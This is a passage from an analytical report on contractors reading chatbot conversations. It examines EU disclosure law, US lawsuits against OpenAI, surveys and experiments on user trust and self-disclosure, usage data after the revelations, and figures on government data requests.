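Christakis does not treat the replies as reliable evidence of what the companies do, since chatbots can invent facts about themselves. He asked one question, and might have received different replies with other wording or on another day. The question was about ideas leaking through a model, so the replies don't show how the chatbots would have answered someone who asked whether a contractor could read their messages. A provider could make such answers more reliable by having the chatbot quote the current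 policy and link to the relevant setting.

### The duty to inform in Europe

European data protection law requires companies to tell people who will receive their personal data, or at least what kinds of recipient will. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice clarified this duty in *EDPS v SRB*. The case began when an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under code numbers instead of names, and had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive them.

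The agency argued that Deloitte could not tell who had written the comments. The court held that this did not settle whether the agency had to inform people. Constantin explains that the duty applies when an organisation collects the data, before any transfer, and depends on whether that organisation can identify the people concerned.

She applies the same reasoning to Project Lily. OpenAI de-identifies conversations before contractors read them, but it knows whose they are when it collects them. Its duty to inform European users therefore doesn't depend on whether the contractors could identify them. The court did not consider chatbots, and it was interpreting the rules for EU institutions, which closely resemble those for companies.

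OpenAI's strongest answer is that it does inform users. Its help page mentions human access, and its privacy policy lists the kinds of service provider that receive data. The law allows a company to name categories of recipient, so OpenAI may not need to identify Mercor. It is harder to say whether general wording on pages that few people open is clear enough to count as informing users, and *EDPS v SRB* does not settle this.

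Even a more prominent warning wouldn't remove a company's legal responsibilities. In May 2024 a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, reported on ChatGPT. It concluded that a company may not shift its legal responsibilities onto users, for example by stating in its terms that they are responsible for what they type. Christakis applies this to Gemini, arguing that Google deserves credit for telling people not to enter what a reviewer shouldn't see, but must still handle that information lawfully if they enter it anyway.

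Italy's regulator has already fined OpenAI €15 million, of which €9 million was for processing personal data without an adequate legal basis. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign on television and radio. OpenAI said it would appeal, so the fine shows how one regulator read the law and is not a final ruling. The case predates the Project Lily revelations.

### The American lawsuits

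Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were and let outsiders review conversations without users' consent, according to Law360. No court has decided whether the allegations are true or whether the case can proceed on behalf of other users.

Another proposed class action against OpenAI, filed on October 13, concerns its acquisition of children's data. Eight state attorneys general sued the company the next day, mainly over allegedly false safety claims. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, identify data collection from minors as a recurring concern in the states' complaints. These cases do not depend on whether contractors read conversations.

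In the September case, OpenAI can cite its help page, as it did after the 404 Media story. The plaintiffs can reply that consent means little if users never saw the page. But if the court reasoned as the judge in the Alexa case did, users who never opened OpenAI's help pages would struggle to show that the wording misled them. Anyone who opened the right page would have found a section on human access.

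## What users believe about access and what worries them most

Most Americans already distrusted AI companies before 404 Media published its first story on Project Lily in September 2026. The cause of that distrust is hard to determine, because people who tell a pollster that they don't trust an AI company may be thinking of staff reading their conversations, hackers, Elon Musk, or a wrong answer about a medicine.

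### What national polls asked

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults from February 17 to 23, 2026, for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. About six in ten were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Roughly seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3% expected it to become more secure. Both questions were about AI in general, and about half the respondents never use chatbots. People who answered "less secure" could have been thinking of hackers stealing their bank details rather than of chat logs.

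A CNN poll released in June 2026 came closer to measuring trust in providers. In it, 69% of Americans had little or no trust that AI developers would act in their users' interests, according to ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026). The question was about goodwill and didn't mention privacy.

Health polls come closer to measuring concern about chat logs, but their results depend heavily on the wording. KFF, a health policy research group, found that 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information people give to AI tools. Even among those who had shared their own, 65% were concerned. The poll surveyed 1,343 adults from February 24 to March 2, 2026, according to SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*. PBS's *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* shows that the 77% combines "very" and "somewhat" concerned adults.

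In June 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults and asked those who use chatbots for health how comfortable they would be sharing personal health information with one. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that 29% of these users would be extremely or very comfortable, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too or not at all comfortable. Most Americans worry about medical privacy in chatbots, but most people who use chatbots for health are at least somewhat comfortable sharing health information with them, and many people probably belong to both majorities.

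### Polls by companies that sell privacy

The most detailed questions about chat logs come from DuckDuckGo, a search engine company with a commercial interest in the subject. Its Duck.ai service hides users' internet addresses from the companies behind the chatbots. DuckDuckGo surveyed 1,944 American adults from an online panel between June 17 and 27, 2026. Only 14% mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data, and 39% did not trust them at all, according to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026).

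The survey questions about knowledge are more useful than the ones about trust. In DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), only 25% of respondents knew that courts or the police can subpoena conversations, and 43% knew none of six facts about how companies store, review and disclose them, including that human employees can review them. So at least 43% didn't know about human review, and the true figure is probably higher because some people will have known another of the facts but not this one.

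DuckDuckGo also says that once people learn how most AI companies use their conversations, most don't like it. It bases this on the 58% who were uncomfortable with companies using their conversations to train AI, but many of them may have been uncomfortable before the survey told them anything. To show that the information changed their minds, DuckDuckGo would have needed to ask a similar group the same question without giving them the information first.

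Surveys by other companies found similar concerns. In a 2025 survey by Usercentrics, which sells consent-collection software, 59% of 10,000 consumers in Europe and the United States were uncomfortable with companies using their data to train AI, according to PPC Land. In April 2026 Cloaked, which sells tools for hiding personal details, found that 18% of 1,009 Americans trusted AI to keep their data secure. The questions differ too much to compare the results directly. Companies that sell privacy products also have little reason to publish surveys in which customers feel safe. But Pew, which sells no such products, also found that most people expect their information to become less secure.

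### An experiment with 300 ChatGPT users

Polls can show that people are worried, but not which feature of a situation worries them. To find out, Tran and colleagues ran a factorial vignette experiment, in which researchers vary several features of a short scenario at once.

Each of the 300 participants read 30 scenarios in which some organisation received their ChatGPT conversations. A computer chose seven features at random:

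- the recipient, such as a hospital, an insurance company or a big tech company
- the recipient's location
- the purpose, such as advertising or training AI
- which conversations it received
- whether anyone had asked for consent, informed the user or done neither
- whether the conversations were anonymous
- whether software had removed identifying details

Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the use was appropriate and that it would concern them, giving 9,000 ratings on each question. Because the scenarios combine features at random, consent appears about as often with a hospital as with an insurer. If people rate use by the hospital as more appropriate on average, the recipient is the likely reason. The method also avoids asking people directly whether consent matters to them, a question to which almost everyone would say yes.

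The researchers analysed the ratings with a linear mixed model, which splits each rating into parts:

rating = baseline + effects of the seven features + the person's usual level + leftover variation

The model is "mixed" because it estimates each person's usual level of concern separately. Some people rate everything as alarming, and 30 alarmed ratings from one of them are not 30 independent opinions. Without this adjustment, ratings from a few habitual worriers could look like an effect of the scenarios.

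In the baseline scenario, a US hospital asks for consent and then receives anonymous conversations, with no identifying details, to improve people's experience with AI. This is about as reassuring as the scenarios get. The model's estimates for it are 41 for appropriateness and 62 for concern. The table shows how these estimates change when one feature differs.

| Change from the baseline | Appropriateness | Concern |
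|---|---|---|
| Nobody informed the user | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| Someone informed the user but didn't ask for consent | −0.4 (not detectable) | +0.2 (not detectable) |
| Conversations not anonymous | −1.4 | +1.1 (narrowly missed significance) |
| Identifying details left in | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Big tech company instead of a hospital | +1.3 (not detectable) | +0.2 (not detectable) |
| Advertising instead of improving the experience | −0.7 (not detectable) | +0.1 (not detectable) |

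The safeguards reduce people's disapproval of sharing, but only slightly. Removing all three lowers the appropriateness score by about 7.5 points, to 34. Even with all three in place, the score is below the neutral point of 50.

Tran and colleagues emphasise asking people for consent in advance, but their own estimates suggest that telling people achieved almost as much. Scenarios in which the user had only been informed scored within half a point of those with consent, while acceptance dropped when the user didn't know. This supports the idea that secrecy itself makes people less accepting. It doesn't show that a help page is enough, because the user in the scenario had been informed and a ChatGPT user who never opens the help page has not.

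### Why the recipient made no detectable difference

Surprisingly, participants rated a hospital and a big tech company about the same. The same people did distinguish between uses when a question drew attention to them. When Tran and colleagues asked about one use at a time, willingness to have conversation history improve search results averaged 48 out of 100, compared with 27 for making participants' social media posts more popular. Not caring who gets their conversations therefore probably doesn't explain why they rated the hospital and the tech company so similarly.

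Another possibility is blanket distrust: people consider any sharing of their conversations wrong and don't much mind who receives them. The low baseline supports this, and the researchers lean towards it. But it can't be the whole explanation, because participants who rejected all sharing equally would not have responded to the safeguards either.

The design of the experiment may also have hidden real differences. The opening sentence of each scenario gave the recipient, its location and the purpose all at once. The three safeguards came last, each in a separate short sentence, where someone on their twentieth scenario was more likely to notice them. There were also seven recipients but only two or three versions of each safeguard, so each recipient appeared less often and the estimates for recipients are less precise. A rough 95% range for the difference in concern between a tech company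 and a hospital runs from −2.0 to +2.4, so the effect could be nearly as large as that of not informing the user. The appropriateness ratings are more conclusive, and make it unlikely that participants considered the tech company more than about one point worse than the hospital.

Another problem is that the model averaged each feature's effect over all the others. According to contextual integrity, combinations of features matter. People might accept a hospital receiving their conversations about health but not those about a legal dispute, and feel the opposite about a legal charity. Averaging could cancel out such differences. The researchers acknowledge that their methods can't isolate more complex flows of information.

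Location also had no detectable effect on concern, even when the recipient was in China. The published estimates of its effect on appropriateness repeat those for two of the recipients, apparently by mistake, so they can't be used as evidence.

All the scenarios differ from Project Lily because the recipients are outside organisations rather than contractors working for OpenAI. Participants also never learned whether a person or a computer would read the conversations. The experiment is therefore evidence about sharing in general, and only indirectly about human review.

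### How sensitive conversations seem

In the same survey, 82% of participants classed chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and most of them chose "sensitive". Participants considered these conversations more sensitive than emails and social media posts but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls. The researchers found no significant difference in sensitivity between chatbot conversations and browsing history.

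Tran and colleagues also asked what participants would trade for more personalised replies or for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. Most refused to give a chatbot access to their email, device or search history. In exchange for the subscription, participants' average willingness to give access was 25 out of 100 for email, 27 for the device and 37 for search history.

The figure for chatbot history was 61, however, so people were willing on average to trade the conversations they had just called sensitive for better replies. This may be because the chatbot's provider already has those conversations, and using them to improve replies is close to people's original purpose in typing them. Giving a chatbot access to an inbox would share messages from a different setting, many of them written by other people. The researchers added these questions after registering their study plan, so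 the results are more exploratory than those of the main experiment. The participants were also more often male, Democratic and college-educated than Americans in general.

### How much human readers worry people

*Hoovered up as a data point*, a study published in 2025 by Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, surveyed 211 people in Britain who used a chatbot at least once a month and asked them directly about staff reading conversations. One of the five authors works at Google. The researchers left privacy out of the survey's title and description to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it.

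For each of ten scenarios, participants said whether they had heard of it, whether they thought it was possible, and how much it concerned them. The table shows seven of the ten.

| Scenario | Thought it possible | Had heard of it | Quite or very concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company trains its models on conversations | 99% | 76% | 9% |
| The company's staff read a user's conversations | 91% | 40% | 25% |
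| The authorities use conversations as evidence | 93% | 46% | 29% |
| A browser extension leaks conversations | 89% | 25% | 45% |
| Advertisers buy insights about a user's health | 92% | 39% | 52% |
| Credit agencies buy predictions about a user's finances | 80% | 20% | 59% |
| Hackers leak conversations, names and email addresses | 94% | 52% | 63% |

Most people found it easy to believe that staff could read conversations, but most had never heard of it happening. Staff access worried them much less than hackers or companies that might use the information to make money from them, and almost half were only slightly concerned or not concerned at all. The researchers suggest that people distinguish between a reputable organisation looking at their data and someone reusing it commercially.

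That explanation is plausible, but the staff scenario may have sounded milder than the reality. It mentioned the company's own staff, but not hundreds of contractors at outside firms or a summary of the user's other conversations. It also described no harm from staff reading the conversations, whereas the scenarios about advertisers and credit agencies included a harmful consequence. People might have been more worried if the scenario had included a staff member recognising the user as a neighbour.

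Training worried the British participants least, whereas 58% of respondents to DuckDuckGo's survey were uncomfortable with it. This may be partly because the British participants were all chatbot users, while DuckDuckGo's sample also included non-users, and because "uncomfortable" is a weaker word than "concerned". The British participants may also have imagined training as something a computer does alone. If so, their low concern is weak evidence of how they would react to contractors reading conversations for training.

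### Mistaken beliefs about deletion and opting out

Malki and colleagues also showed participants a mock settings page and asked what the controls would do. 54% correctly answered that if they opted out of training, the company would stop using their data in future but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the model would lose what it had learned from them, and 10% thought the company would keep training on their data anyway.

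Beliefs about deletion were less accurate. Asked how soon a deleted chat history would be permanently gone, 76% said immediately and 12% said within days. OpenAI's standard deletion period is up to 30 days. Forty-three percent also expected the model to lose the patterns it had learned from their conversations, either immediately or within days.

These mistakes mostly make the controls seem more powerful than they are. A man who deletes a conversation about his drinking may believe that nobody can read it anymore. If he later learns that the company kept it for weeks, he could reasonably feel deceived, even if the company had disclosed the delay. The company could reduce this kind of distrust by explaining the delay beside the delete button.

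### Mistaken beliefs about medical confidentiality

Some users make the more serious mistake of believing that chatbot providers have a legal duty of confidentiality. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. Seven believed that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, or similar rules protected these conversations. HIPAA generally doesn't apply to chatbot providers.

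The participants had reasons for believing this. One woman had always signed confidentiality documents when she saw a therapist, so she assumed the ChatGPT terms she accepted contained something similar. A man who used Gemini thought the same rules should apply to health information wherever he shared it, because it was equally sensitive. That is a reasonable view of what the law should be, but the law does not work that way.

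Another woman felt safer describing traumatic experiences to ChatGPT because it "isn't an actual person" and wouldn't judge her. But her sense of safety depends on no person reading the conversation later. The interviews took place in August and September 2024, two years before the reports about Project Lily.

Kwesi and colleagues also found that some participants guarded their financial details more carefully than their feelings. They call this "intangible vulnerability", meaning that people undervalue emotional disclosures because the harm is harder to picture than a stolen credit card. Similarly, in the British survey, 93% were not at all willing to give a chatbot their banking details, compared with 21% for their health and medical history, even though an exposed psychiatric history can't be cancelled like a stolen card.

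Twenty-one interviews can show that a belief exists and how people arrive at it, but not how common it is. Seven of the 21 interviewees believed HIPAA protects them, but the share among all users could differ. People who already confide in a chatbot every month may also be more likely to believe it is safe.

### Other explanations for the distrust

Access to conversations and secrecy about it could make people distrust AI companies, but so could several other things, including a general dislike of the industry. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that 65% of people in politically competitive congressional districts viewed AI companies unfavourably in July 2026. The same share agreed that the companies' chief executives belong to a "corrupt elite" that profits from harmful products and manipulates politics. That statement combines several accusations,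 none of them about privacy.

Pew's results also suggest that politics affects trust in AI companies. In February 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, whereas two years earlier Gottfried and colleagues had found no meaningful difference between the parties. Nothing suggests that providers handle Democrats' conversations differently, so the gap is probably not due to who can read them. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 48% of people had no trust at all in the US government to protect their data, compared with 39% for large AI companies, so some of the distrust may apply to any large institution that holds personal data.

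Doubts about accuracy are harder to separate from doubts about privacy because people often have both. In *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked Americans who never use chatbots about five possible reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, concern about how their personal information would be used for 54%, and doubts about accuracy for 45%. Including minor reasons, the shares were 79% for privacy and 76% for accuracy, so at least 55% named both. Tran and colleagues found almost identical average concern about inaccurate information and about misuse of personal information, at 73 out of 100 for each.

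In F-Secure's *Consumer AI survey April 2026* (2026), 51% of non-users said they still wouldn't use a chatbot if it came with a strong security guarantee. F-Secure sells security software, so this result runs against its commercial interest. These people may object to something other than security, or they may not believe guarantees.

The British survey had separate questions about hackers and staff, and people were much more concerned about hackers. In the interviews about mental health, 13 of the 21 participants raised unwanted sharing with employers, insurers or other third parties, and only five focused on hacking. In both studies, people seemed to worry most about what somebody might do with the information. An employer who learns about someone's depression, for example, is much more threatening than an unknown engineer who reads about it.

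### Which studies can separate the causes

Tran and colleagues' experiment provides the best evidence that secrecy matters, because it randomly varied which scenarios included a statement that nobody had informed the user. However, it measured whether people accepted a hypothetical transfer of data, not whether they trusted OpenAI. The British survey distinguishes concern about staff from concern about hackers, the police and advertisers, but people can be concerned about a company they trust. Pew's question to non-users separates privacy from accuracy, but "how their personal information will be used" could cover contractors, training, advertising and theft. The broad polls on trust in AI companies can't separate any of these causes.

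Users' explanations give some support to the idea that opacity causes distrust. Malki and colleagues asked participants to describe the privacy challenges they faced and possible solutions. Of the 151 who gave a usable answer, 21 complained of a deliberate lack of transparency, while only four blamed the technical complexity of AI. One wrote that "you’re not sure what you’re even being asked permission for". In the American interviews, 13 of the 21 participants said that chatbots weren't transparent enough about how they handled data. Both sets of questions were about privacy, so they encouraged complaints about it. People who distrust a company for other reasons may also be quicker to assume that it is hiding something.

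Researchers could test whether access to conversations itself lowers trust by randomly assigning ChatGPT users to read about contractors rating conversations, a data breach, a harmful wrong answer or something unrelated, and then measuring their trust in OpenAI's competence, goodwill and honesty. If it does, the first group should trust OpenAI less than the last. To test the effect of secrecy separately, the researchers could tell half of the first group that OpenAI had clearly announced the practice and the other half that journalists had uncovered it.

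The average result could still be misleading, because some users underestimate their privacy and others overestimate it. Kwesi and colleagues interviewed one woman who assumed that whoever was behind ChatGPT probably sold anything she said about her mental health. An accurate account of what OpenAI does might reassure her but would alarm someone who believed that HIPAA protected their conversations. If the two groups were the same size, average trust might hardly change even though both had changed their minds.

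## How concern changes what users do

Someone who learns that contractors may read their conversations can avoid certain topics, leave out names, change a setting, use temporary chats, switch to another chatbot, stop using chatbots or carry on as before. Outsiders can't see most of these choices, so researchers usually have to ask people what they do. The main exceptions are collections of real conversations and estimates of app use, which record behaviour directly but not the reasons for it.

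### What users say they hold back

Some of the most detailed accounts of users withholding information come from people who use AI companions, chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI that act as a friend or partner. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 of them in February and March 2025. Many talked to their companions about their health, families or relationships, but were careful with anything that could link what they said to them. Four used fake names, four withheld photographs and one signed up with a separate email address. One participant said text couldn't really be traced back to them, but a face could.

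That may be too optimistic, since a reader could still recognise someone by their story.

Fewer interviewees described avoiding whole topics. One discussed sex and relationships but kept back "deep, deep secrets". Another was more careful with ChatGPT than with a companion chatbot, because the companion felt more like a person and ChatGPT like a "very intelligent box". This difference has little to do with who can read the conversations. The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes experiments in which people also worried less about privacy and were more willing to disclose personal information when a chatbot seemed more human.

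The interviewees mostly protected themselves before sending a message. One suspected that the company kept a copy of deleted chats, and another felt they had little control beyond choosing what to type. Fifteen interviews can't show how common any of this is. Chiu and Foote also recruited partly from a Reddit forum for Replika users, where they were unlikely to find people who had quit the app over privacy.

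Evidence about settings is weaker. Gumusel and colleagues asked people what they intended to do, but only the providers know how many people actually opt out of training or use temporary chats. Even the providers would have to guess whether someone used a temporary chat for privacy or to keep their history tidy.

### What people type in real conversations

Real conversations show how much people disclose when they use chatbots as normal. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) analysed WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's main models. The researchers who built WildChat gave people free access to a chatbot if they agreed to share their conversations.

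Mireshghallah and colleagues sampled 5,000 English conversations, at most one from each internet address. They used commercial software to find personal details, and GPT-4 to label the tasks and sensitive topics. They then checked some labels by hand and dropped the least reliable categories.

The software found personal details in more than 70% of the users' queries, even though WildChat's creators had already tried to remove them. Almost 15% mentioned something sensitive that such software doesn't look for, such as sexual preferences or drug use. About half of the translation requests contained personal details, perhaps because people paste in whole letters and emails. One user had typed a real passport number.

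The 70% overstates how much people revealed about themselves. It includes the names of organisations and fictional characters, and details about other people, such as a student in a recommendation letter. The software also sometimes mistook computer code for a personal detail.

These users had agreed to share their conversations, so the results suggest that such consent doesn't stop people from disclosing sensitive things. But users may not have been thinking about who would read their messages as they typed, and people who strongly objected to sharing would not have taken part. The researchers acknowledge that free access may also have attracted users with sensitive or forbidden requests. The conversations predate Project Lily, so they can't show how people reacted to it, and chat logs don't record what people decided not to type.

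### The privacy paradox

Researchers call the gap between the concern people express about privacy and what they actually disclose the privacy paradox. The ChatGPT users surveyed by Tran and colleagues are an example, since most called chatbot conversations sensitive but nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT. To see why this need not be irrational, suppose that a person discloses something when:

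benefit of the answer > chance of exposure × harm if exposed

Someone can therefore be very worried about exposure and still disclose, if they think it unlikely or badly need the answer.

Ignorance can distort this calculation by making exposure seem less likely than it is, as it did for the American interviewees who thought a health privacy law protected their conversations. In another experiment, researchers promised to anonymise participants' conversations and not share them. They found that 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of privacy risks, and 27% did not understand how chatbot providers handle data. Yet participants who knew more about privacy did not consistently protect themselves, and some of the more expert ones were too relaxed. Participants may be more careful on an ordinary chatbot, since the researchers had promised them anonymity.

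Resigned users know about the risk but think they can't do anything about it. One of Chiu and Foote's interviewees didn't "really care too much" and doubted that their data would matter in the long run. Such remarks are hard to interpret, because someone who has given up on privacy may say the same thing as someone who never valued it much.

Other interviewees thought that telling the companion more would bring them better conversations and more emotional support, and they seemed to be deliberately giving up some privacy in exchange. Several worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it having too much of their data. The fake names fit this explanation best, because they reduce the chance of exposure without giving up the benefit. People who saw no risk, or who thought precautions were useless, would have little reason to use a fake name.

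Users can make a reasoned choice and still choose badly because they have the facts wrong. For example, someone who thinks that deleting a conversation erases it immediately may weigh the benefits sensibly but underestimate the risk.

The explanations imply different responses if a provider told users clearly that people may read their conversations. Users who didn't know this should become more careful. Resigned users should change little unless they also get a control they believe works. Users making a deliberate trade should change only if the news makes exposure seem more likely or more harmful than they had assumed.

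### When people think someone is watching

In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested whether people are less open when they believe a person is watching. They recruited 239 people through Craigslist for a spoken interview with a virtual human, an animated character on a screen. The interview began with easy questions, moved on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and ended with happier subjects, such as what the participant was most proud of.

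The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the character. They told the others that it was like a puppet, and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them. They assigned these descriptions at random, regardless of whether a person or a computer was really in control. Everyone heard that they would be anonymous and alone in the room. Afterwards, participants filled in questionnaires about their fear of being judged and their tendency to present themselves favorably.

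| Average score | Told a computer was in control | Told a person was in control | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of being judged | 16.5 | 18.6 | about 0.4 |
| Managing one's image | 56.3 | 59.8 | 0.37 |
| Ease of using the system | 72.5 | 68.5 | 0.30 (not statistically significant) |

The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The paper gives 0.75 for fear, but this doesn't fit its other numbers. With two groups of about the same size, d can be estimated from F, the result of the statistical test, and its degrees of freedom, which reflect the sample size:

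d ≈ 2 × √(F ÷ degrees of freedom) = 2 × √(4.90 ÷ 130) ≈ 0.39

This is a modest effect. If someone picked one person at random from each group, the one who believed a human was in control would have the higher fear score about 61% of the time, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

Participants' fear and image management depended on who they believed was in control, while who was really in control made no detectable difference. One participant said of the people listening, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." The effect was not limited to questionnaire answers. According to Health Exec's *Patients share more with virtual docs*, participants who thought they were talking to a computer showed their sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

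The analysis covers only 154 of the 239 people. The researchers excluded most of the others for not believing what they had been told about who was in control. The results therefore apply to people who were convinced, but most chatbot users who click past a notice about human review may never form a clear belief about it.

The observer in this experiment was also watching live, whereas a contractor reads a conversation later and doesn't see a username. Gratch and colleagues cite research in which people answered an interviewer's questions more honestly when they could seal their answers in an envelope, though they knew someone would read them eventually. People may therefore hold back less when they are read later, and if so, the experiment overstates the effect of a programme like Project Lily. But it may also understate the effect, because nobody told the participants that hundreds of strangers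 at outside companies would rate them.

*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compares a chatbot that presented itself as a companion that remembered past chats with one that acted like a stranger each time. Each participant talked with one of the two chatbots over two days.

When the first conversation was about emotions, people felt more comfortable opening up to the "stranger", a chatbot that forgot earlier conversations, than to the "companion", which remembered them. Some found the companion intrusive unless they had first got to know it through less risky, factual questions. When the first conversation was factual, the difference in comfort disappeared and people enjoyed the companion more. The experiment measured how people felt about a chatbot's memory, not how they would react to a human reader, but it suggests that forgetting can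 make people more comfortable even when no other person is involved.

*Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), a short review by Samuel Cox, describes two experiments that bear more closely on human readers. In one, people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a face than to a human interviewer or an animated character. In another, people were more willing to disclose to an "algorithm" than to a person or an AI assistant. Cox also notes that studies conflict on whether a more human presence discourages disclosure, and the interviews with companion users suggest that it can encourage it. The studies may conflict because a humanlike chatbot can seem both more judgmental and more sympathetic, and which of these matters more may depend on the person and the subject.

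### What happened to usage after the revelations

Users can react quickly when a provider's conduct angers them. On February 28, 2026, after OpenAI announced a deal with the US Department of War, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before. One-star reviews in Apple's American app store rose by 775%, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), published by the app-data firm Sensor Tower. Anthropic had declined to work with the department, and on March 2 its chatbot Claude overtook ChatGPT in daily American downloads for the first time.

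Uninstalls are observed behaviour, which is much better evidence than a survey in which people say they would leave, but they can quadruple in a day and still involve a small share of users. The number of Americans using ChatGPT each day was down only 2% from the previous week. Visits to its website were down 17%, but both comparisons appear to be between a Sunday and a Monday, so the weekend may explain part of each fall.

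Some of those who left would probably have switched anyway. Fortune (2026) had already reported at the start of February that Gemini's share of the chatbot app market had risen from 14.7% to 25.2%, and Grok's from 1.6% a year earlier to 15.2%. The protest shows that if many users left in anger, their departure would be visible in daily app data. But because it was about a military contract, it isn't evidence of how users would react to news about who reads their conversations.

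No comparable daily figures appear to be public for August 26, 2025, when OpenAI published its post about referring users to the police, or for September 14, 2026, when 404 Media published its first report on Project Lily. The available data are mostly monthly totals, and they show no clear fall around either date.

| | Police-referral post, August 2025 | Contractor report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
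| Usage | Worldwide sessions flat since July; American use still growing | Record month for ChatGPT |
| Other privacy news | Shared chats found in Google searches; court order to keep deleted chats | Lawsuit over contractors' access |
| Other possible influences | Return to school; competition | Growth since July; another OpenAI scandal; competition |

*AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, by the marketing agency Graphite, estimates chatbot use from Similarweb's traffic data. Worldwide sessions on five leading chatbots stopped growing in July 2025, according to these estimates. OpenAI's post about the police can't have caused this, because it was published a month later. American use kept growing, and by December it was four times as high as a year earlier.

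Other measures also show no sign that people left. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* reports that ChatGPT had more than 750 million weekly users by September 2025 and 800 million in early October. The research group Epoch AI found that ChatGPT users spent 17 minutes a day in the app in November, about 6% more than in March.

Even if usage had fallen in August 2025, it would have been hard to attribute the drop to the police post. Three weeks earlier, Morris (2025) had reported complaints about searchable shared chats, and the court order to keep deleted conversations was still in force. A user who quit at the end of August could have been reacting to any of these, or could have left for an unrelated reason.

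ChatGPT had a record 61.35 billion sessions in September 2026, according to *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026). But 404 Media didn't publish its report until nearly halfway through the month, and ChatGPT had been growing again since July. A week before the report, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) described another incident that OpenAI had failed to disclose. Claude's six-month retention rate for new users had also risen from 25% to 45%, according to *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026). This could reflect a better product as easily as distrust of OpenAI.

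Monthly totals are too crude to show a small reaction. Sessions across six leading chatbots grew by 37% in the year to September 2026, an average of about 2.7% a month. If the contractor report had reduced ChatGPT's sessions by 1%, ordinary growth could have hidden the loss.

The totals also have weaknesses. Graphite estimates that 83% of chatbot use worldwide is in mobile apps, but it could check Similarweb's figures only for websites. Graphite's chief executive, who wrote the analysis, discloses a financial interest in showing that AI is large and growing. The totals also count sessions rather than people, so heavier use by some people can hide the departure of others.

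Session counts miss the changes that privacy worries seem most likely to cause. Someone who stops telling ChatGPT about their depression but still asks it for recipes may open the app just as often.

### How to measure the change

OpenAI could measure part of the effect from its own records, because every deletion, opt-out and temporary chat passes through its servers. It could compare users in countries where the contractor story got heavy coverage with users in countries where it got little. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

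effect = (after − before, heavy coverage) − (after − before, little coverage)

In an invented example, daily opt-outs per 100,000 users rise from 20 to 50 where coverage is heavy and from 20 to 25 where it is light. The estimated effect is 30 − 5, or 25 extra daily opt-outs per 100,000 users. The subtraction removes influences that affect both groups, such as a new model or a redesigned settings page. It works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which researchers could partly check by comparing the groups' trends over the previous months.

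Measuring what people withhold requires an experiment. Researchers could run their own chatbot service and randomly assign volunteers to one of three versions: one where nobody reads the conversations, one where only software scans them, and one where contractors read some of them with the names removed. Each group would be told plainly and truthfully how its version works, then use it for several weeks, long enough for researchers to see whether people forget about the reader. Software on the volunteers' own devices could count names and sensitive topics, so researchers could measure disclosure without reading the conversations.

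The number of volunteers depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference between two groups at the usual standard of statistical significance, a rule of thumb is:

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Detecting an effect the size of the one on fear in the virtual-interviewer experiment (d of about 0.4) would require about 100 people per group. If a contractor who reads the conversation later has only half the effect of someone watching live, each group would need about 400. The volunteers should also have another way to get help in a crisis, because those who expect a reader might not tell the chatbot that they are suicidal.

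## What providers publish and what in-chat privacy tools achieve

Providers do not publish the records that would show how users react to human readers. Most of the figures they release about access to chat logs count government requests, which are probably one of the rarest ways for a conversation to reach another person.

### Government requests

OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on requests for user data every six months. Content requests are for what users typed and what the chatbot replied, while non-content requests are for account details such as a name or email address. Emergency requests come without a court order, when someone may be in danger.

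| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

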